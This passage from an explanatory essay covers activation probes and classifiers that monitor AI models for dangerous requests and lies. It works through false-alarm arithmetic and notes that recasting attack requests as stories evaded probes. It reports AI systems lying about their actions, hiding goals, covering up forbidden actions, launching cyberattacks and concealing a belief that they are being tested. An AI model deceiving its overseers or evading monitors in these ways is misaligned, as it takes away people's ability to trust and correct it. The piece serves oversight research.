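These models had been fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning without further safety training, and many of their responses were unsafe. Better-trained models might give a probe less to detect. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier also slightly beat the probe on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal they found may only correlate with the response, and that human overseers may struggle to interpret the probe's decisions.

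### What Google and Anthropic have built

Google built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users are asking for something harmless. They then combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A request with a low probe score goes through, one with a high score is flagged, and anything in between goes to Flash for a second check. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

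When Gemini rewrote attack requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Probe accuracy can also fall when the model changes or when its inputs change, for example from short prompts to very long ones.

Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the response is being written. It uses the hidden states from all layers, and its training averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

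final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The system ran for a month in a *shadow deployment*, scoring real traffic without acting on the result. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 50 (0.05%). Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made it unusable. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

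Both systems are used for a task where a verdict works well. The operator wants to block dangerous responses, a wrongly blocked user loses relatively little, and a second classifier can immediately correct many of the probe's mistakes, so nobody has to know why the score was high. Detecting lies is different because an accusation that a model has a hidden goal should be investigated.

### About three real alarms in a hundred

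Suppose an operator uses the lie detector that caught 94% of false denials and flagged 3% of honest ones, and suppose that one transcript in 1,000 contains a lie. (This rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one.) Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain a lie and 99,900 don't:

true alarms = 100 × 0.94 = 94

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.03 = 2,997

share of alarms that are real = 94 / (94 + 2,997) ≈ 3%

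The detector is still very informative, because a flagged transcript is about 30 times as likely to contain a lie as one picked at random. But someone who treated every alarm as a lie would be wrong 97 times in 100. The result depends heavily on how common lies are:

| Transcripts with a lie | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 2,970 | 24% |
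| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

If there is one lie per 1,000, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 3% to about 0.1%, while still catching 94% of lies, for half the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more lies.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because the monitor scores every step. If each innocent step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, an honest run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one. Steps in the same run resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but an operator should measure false alarms per run as well as per step. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

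Thresholds are also easy to set wrongly. An earlier deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the correct detection rate was 73.2%.

A second review can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, 85 real and 150 false alarms remain, so 36% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for combining different kinds of monitor. Their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

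The few lies that investigators confirm can improve the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positive ones, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Operators have plenty of harmless transcripts to use as negative examples, even when investigators have found only a few real lies.

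### What an investigator needs next

Suppose an agent finishes a job and writes, "I updated the invoices and changed nothing else," and the monitor scores this 0.97 for "lying". The investigator can't tell from the score which part is false, what the agent actually did, or whether an instruction or a role-play explains the statement. If the agent did lie, the company also can't tell whether it was hiding a mistake or pursuing a goal of its own. The company needs to know because such a goal is likely to cause trouble again in other conversations.

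When a monitor flags a contextual falsehood, the investigator can usually check it without reading the model's hidden states. For example, if the logs contradict an agent's report of which files it changed, the alarm was correct. An introspective falsehood, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, leaves no such record. The investigator has only the monitor's score and a denial that an honest model could also have written, so the verdict adds more here than it does for a contextual falsehood but is harder to confirm.

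*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same need at Anthropic. Researchers there have had to investigate AI systems that launched cyberattacks on real people and systems, or that tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on learning what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision.

The model's written reasoning is the first place to look, since it already exists and the model may have stated its motive there outright, as Cooney and colleagues' models did. But the absence of a stated motive proves little, and Chan and colleagues' example shows that the reasoning can suggest the opposite of what the model does. Written reasoning may also become less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,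 and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A second language model can read the whole transcript, compare the agent's claims with the logs and quote the passage that looks false. This would clear many false alarms and save the investigator hours of reading. But the second model can't tell from the text alone whether a denial of a hidden goal is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues met a practical obstacle when they tried using commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI as monitors. The providers blocked so many requests that these monitors did worse than the best open ones.

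Tools that translate hidden states into text come closest to supplying what the investigator is missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used such a tool, the one that revealed a planned "rabbit", to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. As in the staged blackmail scenario, a verdict of "no misbehaviour" would not reveal this belief. The researchers also gave the tool to automated investigators that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These investigators did better than those without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

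But these descriptions can be wrong, as Šekrst and Geld warned, so the investigator has to test them. If the description of the invoice agent's state mentions "hiding the deleted records", the investigator can check that claim against the logs. If it mentions a hidden goal, they can rerun the agent in a situation where that goal would change its behavior.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An operator with 3,091 alarms could use the tools' descriptions to decide which transcripts to investigate first. Dismissing an alarm because its description sounded innocent would be riskier, since the tool may have left out the lie.
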